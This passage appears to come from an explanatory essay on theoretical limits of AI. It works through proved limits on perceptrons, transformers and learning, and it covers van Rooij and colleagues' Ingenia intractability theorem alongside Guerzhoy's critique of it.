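In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson disputes the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, though he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. The myth, in his account, is that human-level AI is only a matter of time because engineers have already found the right approach and begun to follow it. He argues that success at narrow tasks such as playing games isn't progress toward human-level AI, and that nobody knows how to program a computer to guess at the best explanation of something, as people do all the time.

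Larson is right that inevitability doesn't follow from possibility, and fusion power shows how long a technology can remain possible in principle without being achieved. His positive case is weaker. Nobody knew in 2021 how to program this kind of guessing, but that doesn't show that no method exists. His narrow examples also aren't typical of the most recent systems. *From AGI to ASI* lists AI work from 2026 that includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These achievements don't establish that AI progress will lead to thinking machines, but they make it harder to dismiss that progress as a series of unrelated tricks.

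Saying that thinking machines are "only a matter of time" also assumes that the chance of success each year won't fall too quickly. Suppose people have a 2 per cent chance each year of finding whatever knowledge is still missing. If that chance never changes, the probability of success is about 64 per cent after 50 years and 87 per cent after 100, and it keeps approaching certainty. If the chance instead shrinks by a twentieth every year, because the easier ideas are found first or funding declines, the probability of ever succeeding is only about a third. Dettmers expects something like the second case, since he thinks that most new ideas in an established field are small refinements of old ones. *From AGI to ASI* considers the opposite possibility, that AI systems will speed up AI research and so raise the yearly chance.

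## How a proved limit on a method works and how far it reaches

Even if people can eventually build a thinking machine, present methods may not be the way to do it. Sceptics sometimes support this view with a theorem about something neural networks cannot do. These theorems are usually correct, but many are much narrower than the conclusions sceptics draw from them.

### The parts of a limit theorem

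A theorem of this kind specifies a class of systems, a task, the resources the systems may use, and the cases in which they must succeed. It then concludes that no system in the class can do what the theorem demands. Wantzel's theorem about trisecting angles with ruler and compasses has all these parts, and each one leaves a way out:

| Part | In Wantzel's theorem | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Unmarked ruler and compasses | Put two marks on the ruler |
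| Task | Trisect the angle exactly | Accept a tiny error |
| Resources | Finitely many steps | Use infinitely many, though only in theory |
| Cases | Every angle | Trisect only angles that cause no trouble, such as a right angle |

Anyone with ruler and compasses can get very close to a third of an angle. One third equals 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, and halving the angle repeatedly produces each of these fractions of it. For a 60-degree angle, adding the first five gives a third of it to within 0.02 degrees.

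The conclusion can also be weaker than it looks, because some proofs depend on an unproven conjecture, such as P ≠ NP.

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than forty results that bear on AI and record whether each has been proved. A law about how well one system can control another holds under perfect information and infinite speed. They count the claim that some AI decisions are unexplainable as unproven, partly because its argument treats an explanation as a mathematical proof. They conclude that some of the theorems are too specific to be very useful or have unstated assumptions that limit where they apply.

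### Exclusive-or and the perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple images. It made its decisions with a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that machines of this type have severe limits.

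The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ could compute it, four conditions would have to hold:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so w₁ > t.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so w₂ > t.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Both weights are greater than t, so their sum is greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t. So w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition.

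Minsky and Papert's main theorems cover a more general machine. It can first compute any features of the image, as long as each feature depends on a limited number of points, and then combines the features in one threshold unit. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one feature depends on every point in the image. Telling whether the number is odd is exclusive-or extended to many inputs.

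Adding a layer overcomes this limit. Let unit A output 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and let unit B output 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. A third unit that outputs 1 when A − B > 0.5 then computes exclusive-or. This was already known in 1969, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function of a fixed set of yes-or-no inputs.

Researchers lacked a good way to train several layers. A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a slight change in a weight usually has no effect on the error and gives no indication of which way to adjust the weight. Minsky and Papert wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension [to more layers] is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Research on them shrank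 in the 1970s, although historians disagree about how much the book contributed.

Backpropagation solved the training problem. It replaces the jump in each unit's output with a smooth curve, so that every weight has some effect on the error, and uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate those effects layer by layer, starting from the output. Several people discovered the method independently. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986 and demonstrated it on several problems, including exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold for the machines they describe, but hardly anyone builds those machines any more.

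### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to every learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, so adding layers does not get around them. The best-known version is David Wolpert's, from 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as showing that every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples over all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

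A world with four objects, A, B, C and D, is enough to show why. Each object has the label 0 or 1, and a learner has found out that A and B both have the label 0. One method, the copier, predicts that C and D are 0 as well. Another, the contrarian, predicts that they are both 1. There are four possibilities for the true labels:

| True labels of C and D | Copier's correct predictions | Contrarian's correct predictions |
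|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both methods get half the labels right on average. Any other method would too, because whatever it predicts for C or D is correct in exactly two of the four rows.

The averages are equal only because each row has the same weight. If the labels 0, 0 have a probability of 0.7 and the other rows 0.1 each, the copier gets 80 per cent right and the contrarian 20 per cent. A learner's expected score is its score on each problem multiplied by the probability of that problem, summed over all problems, so a learner does well if it is good at the problems most likely to occur.

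Equal weights describe a world with almost no patterns in it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a string with a pattern has a low complexity. If someone picks a string of n bits at random, the chance that a program at least k bits shorter than the string can print it is at most 2^(1−k). For k = 20, that is about one in 500,000. Real data have many more patterns. Goldblum and colleagues took networks designed to recognise images and trained them on tables of data on things like advertising clicks and airline delays. The networks could still compress the labels in many of these tables far below their original size. Language models also gave higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, even before training.

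Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single type of model with a preference for simple patterns can learn a wide range of real problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a mathematical counterpart by proving that some algorithms do better than others on average if simpler rules get more weight than complicated ones. But the algorithms in that proof are computable only in the limit, so nobody can run them.

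Another version of the theorem, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, does not rely on weighting all tasks equally. It shows that for every learner there is some task on which that learner will probably do badly, although a different learner would do perfectly. This is a worst-case result, so the task may be one that nobody ever needs to learn.

The theorems cover all learners, including brains. The same kind of brain learns languages, chess and chemistry, so the theorems can't rule out a single learner with that range. They do establish that learning requires an inductive bias, but not whether the methods in use today have a suitable one.

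### Transformers and the class TC⁰

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gathers information for each position in the text by taking a weighted average over other positions. The computer can process all the positions in a layer at once, which makes training fast. But a model with 100 layers performs 100 stages of computation in a row whether its input has ten words or ten thousand.

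In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit consists of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows only polynomially with the input's length. These circuits may also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The paper proves that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

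*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that such results are proved by replacing every part of every layer with a small circuit and joining the circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. The circuit includes majority gates because attention has to compute averages.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the task is to work out their final order after a long list of rearrangements. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), it is widely conjectured that problems of this kind lie outside TC⁰. If the conjecture is true, no transformer that has to answer immediately can give the correct order for lists of every length.

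This limit shares several weak points with Wantzel's theorem. It concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a large model might handle every list of practical length. It also depends on the conjecture, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. More precise arithmetic is less likely to avoid the limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond what is practical.

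Merrill and Sabharwal themselves pointed out the most important exception to their theorem. It doesn't cover a transformer that reads its own earlier output, as language models do whenever they write more than one word. Such a model can write out intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In the cup problem, it can write down the new order after each rearrangement, so each step depends only on the latest order and the next instruction and needs very little depth.

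Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written steps add, for an input of length n:

| Number of written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, such as the cups with their 120 possible orders |
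| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The proof of the last result shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token (a word or symbol) for each of the machine's steps, without copying out the whole tape. Each token records what the Turing machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current place on the tape. It then looks back to the last time the machine was there and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote.

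This construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified design. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* uses different assumptions to show a similar result, that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit of T gates can.

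Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that even a small increase in the number of steps makes new problems solvable. For example, transformers with about n^2.02 steps can solve some problems that transformers with n² steps cannot. The proof starts from a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. Transformers and Turing machines can imitate each other with a moderate loss of speed, so the theorem gives a rough version of the result, in which transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ steps than with t.

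To sharpen the rough version, Le and colleagues lengthen the inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. They then show that if a small increase in steps let transformers solve no new problems, neither would the next, and so on up to t⁹, which contradicts the rough version. So any fixed allowance of steps leaves some solvable problems out of reach. The classical theorem shows the same for ordinary computers and their running time, so this weakness isn't peculiar to transformers.

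The extra steps don't have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which repeatedly pass their internal results through the same layers without writing anything. It cites a proof that they can do whatever deterministic chains of thought can do in the same number of rounds.

All these remedies take time, because each step has to wait for the one before it. Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and called this the parallelism tradeoff. For a model that writes intermediate steps, though, the tradeoff is a resource limit, because with enough steps a transformer can in principle solve every problem that theorists usually count as practical for any computer.

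### LeCun's formula for accumulating errors

A long chain of steps also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun has used this point to argue that models which produce text one token at a time cannot be made reliable without a major redesign. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

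P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01 and n = 500, the chance that every token is right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so a model that gets 99 per cent of its tokens right would almost never write a page without an error.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula describes language models only if errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Suppose instead that errors cluster, so that one answer in fifty has half its tokens wrong and the other forty-nine have no errors. The average error rate per token is still 1 per cent, but 98 per cent of the answers are correct.

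Correction matters just as much. A model can write a wrong line in a calculation, check it, and replace it a few lines later. If it repairs a certain share of its errors before they do any damage, only the remaining ones count:

| Share of errors repaired | Remaining error rate | Chance that 500 tokens lead to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.001 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 95% |

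Living cells depend on this kind of repair. The enzymes that copy DNA insert a wrong letter roughly once in 100,000 letters, which without correction would mean tens of thousands of mistakes each time a human cell copied its genome. Proofreading and later repairs bring the rate down to about one in a billion or less.

A defender of the formula could say that e was meant to count only errors that later text can't correct. That removes the assumption about correction, but then nobody knows the value of e, which may be much smaller than the guess of 1 per cent. Even if the formula is accepted as it stands, it sets no maximum length. An answer has an even chance of being correct when n is about 0.69/e, which is 69 tokens for e = 0.01 and about 6,900 for e = 0.0001. The formula would become a barrier if somebody showed that e can't fall below some level.

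LeCun's worry is still reasonable for tasks in which a model can't detect its own mistakes, because it may build on a false step and never go back to correct it. We can't work out from the formula how often this happens, so it has to be measured in experiments.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) present a limit that they say applies to every possible AGI. They use "consistent reasoning" to mean answering a problem correctly however it is worded. They prove that for some simple problems, any AI that tries to reason consistently and always gives an answer will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory.

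One of their problems is to find how long each of two treatments should last so that a patient receives a total dose of 1 in the shortest time. The treatments deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. If a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, the answer is to use only the faster treatment, for two seconds. If both rates are 1/2, any division of the two seconds is correct.

The problem arises when a question may describe a number by giving a program that calculates it to any desired accuracy. In a simplified version of the construction, the AI always answers, a₂ is 1/2, and a₁ is defined by a program that reports values very close to 1/2 while it runs a copy of the AI on this same question. The program then chooses a₁ so that the AI's answer is wrong. If the answer uses the first treatment at all, the program settles on a value slightly below 1/2, so that only the second treatment should be used. If the answer uses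 only the second treatment, the program settles on a value slightly above 1/2, so that only the first should be used.

Paradoxically, some AI can solve the same collection of problems without ever making a mistake, provided it receives each problem in only one wording. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no checking program can reliably detect the errors, and that adding randomness can't guarantee better odds than a coin toss on every question.

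An AI can avoid this limit if it doesn't always have to answer. Bastounis and colleagues show that there is an AI that takes a time limit along with the question and either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or says "I don't know", much as people do when they give up on a question. With enough time, it solves every problem in the collection that has only one solution.

This makes the paradox a poor argument against thinking machines, and Bastounis and colleagues don't present it as one. They say it shows that human-like intelligence comes with human-like fallibility. A limit that people share can't stop a machine from matching them. At most it rules out a machine that always answers and is never wrong, and Turing never expected that of an intelligent machine.

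The claim that the paradox affects every AGI can also be disputed. The question the AI fails on has to contain the part of its code that handles basic arithmetic, plus at most about 3,300 more characters if the code is in the programming language MATLAB, so for a large system the question could be enormously long. Bastounis and colleagues reply that an AGI must accept questions of any length, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string however long it was. But finding a last digit is much easier than working out what a huge program will do. People can't in general predict what such a program will do, so a thinking machine wouldn't have to either.

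Bastounis and colleagues also give examples of chatbots that solved one version of the dosage problem but failed on another. The questions were short and the chatbots were not designed to be infallible, so the failures may have had more ordinary causes than the paradox.

### What a network can represent and what training can find

Optimists make the opposite mistake when they treat a theorem about what networks can represent as proof that training will succeed. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published universal approximation theorems. They proved that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε > 0, there is a network g with a single layer of units between its input and output such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε everywhere in the region.

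For a function of one variable, this works because subtracting one S-shaped curve from another that rises a little earlier gives a bump, and a row of bumps of different heights can approximate any continuous curve. If the function has d inputs and each is divided into ten intervals, the same approach takes 10^d bumps. For 100 inputs, that is 10^100, more than any computer could store. Cleverer constructions need far fewer units for many functions, but the theorem shows only that some finite number is enough.

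The universal approximation theorem gives neither a method for finding a network's weights nor the number of examples needed to find them. A sufficiently large lookup table can also approximate any continuous function, but people don't take that as evidence that lookup tables will become intelligent.

Minsky and Papert's old problem shows that training can fail to find a rule that a network is able to represent. Each input is labeled by whether it has an odd number of 1s in a fixed, secret subset of its bits. A small network with one hidden layer can represent this rule exactly. But Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the secret one, so it gives training almost no information about which subset to find. In their experiments, training failed once there were about thirty bits. This too is a limit on the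 method, since a program that treats each example as an equation and solves the equations together finds the subset quickly.

Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, objects that the universal approximation theorem is about the wrong level of abstraction, and the theorem is indeed a weak basis for optimism. Bui also claims that neural networks cannot produce AGI at any scale because they are static function approximators. This argument is philosophical and has no theorem behind it, and the results about written steps count against it. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if it can keep reading its own output, even though its parameters stay fixed while it works.

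However, those results are also about representation. They show that suitable parameters exist, and Kolaitis and Sengupta say that connecting such theorems with the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge. To rule out a thinking machine built by statistical learning, a sceptic would need a theorem about learning itself. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have one.

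## The claimed proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues published a theorem that covers every method of learning from data, including methods nobody has invented yet. They say it shows that no such method can produce human-like behaviour in a practical amount of time. If they are right, statistical learning will not produce a human-like machine, even with better networks and faster chips.

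### AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij and colleagues call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer to whom they give every advantage they can. Ingenia wants to build a machine that behaves like a person and has examples of human behaviour to learn from. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias, and Ingenia can keep drawing more from a distribution D. Ingenia can also freely use any learning method. Because they grant that human thought is computation, some program that behaves like a person must exist.

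The formal version of Ingenia's problem is called AI-by-Learning. A string of n bits describes each situation, and B is the set of all behaviours the machine could produce. For each situation s, a smaller set B_s contains the behaviours that people might show. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed size K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

when s comes from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random guess would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. Ingenia's method may fail most of the time, as long as it succeeds with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be non-negligible, which means that for large n they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d.

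This is a very low standard. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and two of them are human-like, so a random guess succeeds 25 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, the margin is one in 10,000. A program that behaved like a person 25.01 per cent of the time would pass, and the method would only have to find such a program once in 10,000 attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues chose easy conditions on purpose, arguing that if even this problem is intractable, the one real engineers face must be at least as hard.

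### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which is not specifically about people. The input is a collection of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of at most k bits, however slow, beats a coin toss by more than 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For n = 10,000 and c = 0.5, this margin is less than 10⁻³⁰. The problem is to find out which is true.

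The two possibilities are very different but hard to tell apart, because labels that follow a complicated rule can look just like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Trying every program isn't practical, since there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose a method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
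2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M on examples from this case to get a program A.
4. Test A on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the best program.
6. If that program does noticeably better than a coin, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

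If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a probability of at least δ(n) of finding one that beats the coin. With δ(n) = 0.01, the probability that 500 runs find at least one is above 99 per cent. If no short program beats the coin, M can't return one, however often it runs. The tests could still give a wrong result by chance, but enough fresh examples make that very unlikely. Since ε(n) and δ(n) shrink no faster than a power of n, the runs and tests together take polynomial time. So M would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which means that M can't exist if no fast solution does.

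### The assumption behind the theorem

*NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) settled a decades-old question by proving that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from this result. Hirahara's reductions and the procedure in the steps above both involve random choices, so the conclusion needs the assumption that no polynomial-time method can solve every problem in NP, even if it may make random choices and occasionally err. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Both are widely believed but unproven.

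Hirahara's result also depends on the size limit K. He describes the setting as lying between "proper" learning, where the learner's answer must have the same restricted form as the rule it seeks, and "improper" learning, where any efficient program is acceptable. His result does not settle whether learning stays NP-hard when the learner may return a program vastly larger than the shortest good one. Cryptographers have reasons to think some rules are unlearnable even then, but those reasons depend on further assumptions, such as the existence of secure ciphers.

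Few computer scientists would reject the theorem because of these assumptions.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that engineers may build systems that handle simple situations, but that the resources needed become astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity. They therefore call any system built in the next few decades at best a "decoy". They expect it to make errors in exponentially many situations and to seem human only to people who haven't tested it thoroughly enough.

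They apply the conclusion to large parts of the mind as well, such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that building the parts separately doesn't help, because anyone who could quickly build and join them could quickly build the whole. They also say that nobody can claim human-like AI is inevitable without a tractable procedure for finding it.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" does not deny that thought is computation. It encourages cognitive scientists to keep using ideas from computing to state theories precisely and to check whether a mind could carry out what a theory requires. It rejects "makeism", its name for the belief that people can explain cognition by building it.

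### The two meanings of D

The Ingenia theorem makes very generous assumptions about the learning methods, the pass mark and the quality of the data. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the problem is the range of cases that a method must handle.

When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour. But their proof requires M to work on whatever distribution a case of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The only restriction is that a fast program can generate examples from it. In their appendix, as Guerzhoy quotes it, M learns "regardless of the distribution". A method that learned human behaviour perfectly might be useless on those other distributions, in which case the third step of the reduction would fail.

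Guerzhoy says the proof can go through if D may be any distribution of this kind. But AI-by-Learning is then the general problem of learning any efficiently computable rule from examples, so it is misnamed. Theorists have known since the 1980s that some such rules are probably unlearnable. Turing made an early attempt at one, a small program that replied to sixteen-figure numbers, and challenged people to predict its replies. But learning can be intractable in general and still be possible in particular cases, such as when people learn French.

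Human behaviour is highly structured. People mostly produce grammatical sentences, and chess players mostly make legal moves. What people see is structured too, since neighbouring points in a natural image tend to have similar colours. Each of these regularities rules out an enormous number of distributions that the proof allows.

This also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. Ingenia's task is easier than an engineer's because the data are perfect and the pass mark is low, but it may also be much harder because Ingenia must handle any distribution. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

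### The ImageNet test

Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by applying its reasoning to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test whether a program can name the main object in a picture. The proof uses no fact about human behaviour except that a fast program can generate examples of it. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet pictures" throughout, the same reasoning "proves" that learning to classify ImageNet pictures is intractable. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to classify these pictures well in 2012.

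A defender of the proof could answer that intractability concerns how computing time grows with the size of the input. ImageNet pictures have a fixed size, so success with them doesn't show what would happen with ever larger ones. Guerzhoy answers this with a second example, learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can compute the average by adding up the pixel values, which takes only twice as long for twice as many pixels. Nobody would call this task intractable, but it can be substituted into the proof just as well.

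The low pass mark causes another problem when the theorem is applied to actual human behaviour. Suppose the behaviours are written replies of 100 characters from an alphabet of 32. There are 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, possible replies. Even if 10²⁰ of them would be natural answers to a given question, a random string has less than one chance in 10¹³⁰ of being one. Chatbots give natural answers to a large share of ordinary questions, so they do far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fall short of even this low pass mark, and they cite strict tests in which AI systems behave differently from people. Those tests may well show that the systems aren't very human-like, but the theorem requires only that they do slightly better than chance.

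A defender of the proof could reply that the situations in these examples are still too simple. However, NP-hardness doesn't give the input size at which a problem becomes impractical. Without that size, the theorem can't show that learning to hold a conversation or do a day's office work is impractical.

### Easy cases of a hard problem

Guerzhoy compares the argument with a mistake about satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is to decide whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list is met. One condition might be "a is true or b is false or c is true". SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard.

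If every condition mentions at most two variables, though, the problem is easy. For example, if the conditions are "a or b", "not b or c" and "not c or d", setting a to false forces b to be true, which forces c and then d to be true. A program can follow such chains quickly, and if one leads to a contradiction, it tries the opposite value for a. With three variables in each condition, a single choice often forces nothing, so the program may have to try very many combinations.

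SAT is NP-complete, but a SAT problem with only two variables is easy to solve. Similarly, to show that learning human behaviour is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and they haven't. Guerzhoy stresses that nobody has shown it to be one of the easy cases either.

A deeper difficulty is that NP-hardness applies to infinite collections of problems, not to a single problem. For any single problem, a program that just prints the right answer is fast, even if nobody knows how to write that program. A theorem about human behaviour would therefore have to define a family of increasingly complex human behaviours and show that no one method can learn them all.

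### Three obstacles to a repair

Could someone fix the proof? Guerzhoy sees three obstacles, though he doesn't claim that they are insurmountable.

Nobody has the mathematical definition of human behaviour that such a proof would need. It might be enough to show that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, but requiring that a fast program can generate the examples falls far short of showing this. That requirement allows people who speak mostly gibberish, and people whose every reply is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way nobody knows how to reverse in practice.

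Another way to repair the proof might be to find some part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, a person can compute a hash function by following instructions with pencil and paper. But learning to do this becomes easier if the training examples include the working, and probably tractable if they also include the code for the procedure. If the examples leave out something essential, the problem is unfair, because other people couldn't solve it either. For example, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict messages that someone has encrypted with a secret list of random numbers.

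The low pass mark makes this repair even harder. Suppose one situation in a hundred involves an unbreakable cipher. A machine that guessed at random in those situations and behaved like a person in the rest would pass easily. The theorem could be saved only if the unlearnable part made up nearly all of human behaviour, or if the theorem were restricted to that part. In the second case, Guerzhoy says, someone would have to explain why failing to learn that part matters.

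The remaining obstacle to the proof is inductive bias. No method learns everything, as the no-free-lunch theorems show, but a method's bias can suit it to a particular subject. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was convolutional, so it looks for the same small patterns, such as edges, everywhere in the picture. That suits photographs, because an edge looks much the same in one corner as in another. A proof about human behaviour would have to show that no practical method has a bias that suits it. Guerzhoy admits that people may never discover a suitable bias for human-level AI, but he argues that nobody has proved that they can't.

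Guerzhoy's criticism removes one reason for thinking that learning must fail, but he doesn't claim that learning will succeed. He says he hasn't proved the opposite of the theorem's headline claim, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable.

Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), lists a journal version of the critique, published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, where the original theorem appeared. In it he sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke. He finds that a surprising number of them come down to the claim that a machine could represent human-level language but couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data. He credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their version precisely enough for others to find the flaw.

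### Evolution and childhood

If producing human-like intelligence is intractable, it is puzzling that evolution produced humans. Guerzhoy raises this problem in the 2026 paper. Suppose that everything on Earth is physical and that, if P ≠ NP, no physical process can tractably produce organisms with human language. Then either P = NP, or something exponentially unlikely happened here, perhaps with an observation selection effect to explain why we see it. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck.

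His own argument about SAT suggests a less drastic answer. Evolution had to produce intelligence only once, not solve every case of an NP-hard problem, and its case may not have been hard. It also had a whole planet and billions of years. Its success therefore gives little reason to doubt P ≠ NP, but it is evidence against the idea that general hardness results determine how hard particular cases are.

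Strictly, the Ingenia theorem doesn't apply to evolution, because evolution had no examples of human behaviour to copy. But evolution is still relevant, because van Rooij and colleagues also write that there is no way to "proceduralise or automate" the creation of minds, and natural selection is an automatic process that created minds.

Childhood is a closer parallel to Ingenia's task. A child receives examples of human behaviour, in much worse conditions than Ingenia's, and within about twenty years behaves like a person in almost every situation. Van Rooij has long argued that whatever minds compute must be tractable, so a child's learning should be tractable. If the theorem applied to the actual distribution of human behaviour, it would imply that children can't learn that behaviour.

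A defender of the proof could reply that children inherit a brain that evolution has already shaped, and that perhaps most of what makes behaviour human is in that inheritance. But Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same structure built in, so the defender would have to say that the hard part is finding such a method. That may be true, but the theorem is about learning from examples once a method is available, not about how hard the method is to discover.

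Children also ask questions, which the formal problem leaves out, and asking can make learning much easier. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner who may ask about examples it chooses, and who gets a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong, can learn any machine with finitely many internal states in polynomial time. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed soon afterwards that learning such machines from random examples alone would be as hard as breaking some well-known ciphers. An AI system that can run experiments or question people isn't limited to Ingenia's position either.

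A thinking machine might not need to learn human behaviour, because it may perform the same tasks in ways no person would. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go without human games to imitate. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" as nearly interchangeable, but their formal problem is only about whether a machine does what people might do.

### The theorem's continued use

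Van Rooij and her colleague Olivia Guest still rely on the result. Their June 2026 article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, warns psychologists against using AI systems as substitutes for human participants or as theories of the mind. They cite the theorem as showing that training AI up to human-level cognition is intractable, and write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". Their preprint's reference list doesn't include Guerzhoy's critique. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources, technology companies "won't even be able to get close".

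An NP-hardness result gives no running time for any particular task, so it can't support a comparison with the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. Much of the advice to psychologists doesn't depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest point out that people used tide tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them, so a system that predicts what people will do doesn't thereby explain why they do it. That would be true even if its predictions were perfect.

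## Whether learning from data leaves out something intelligence needs

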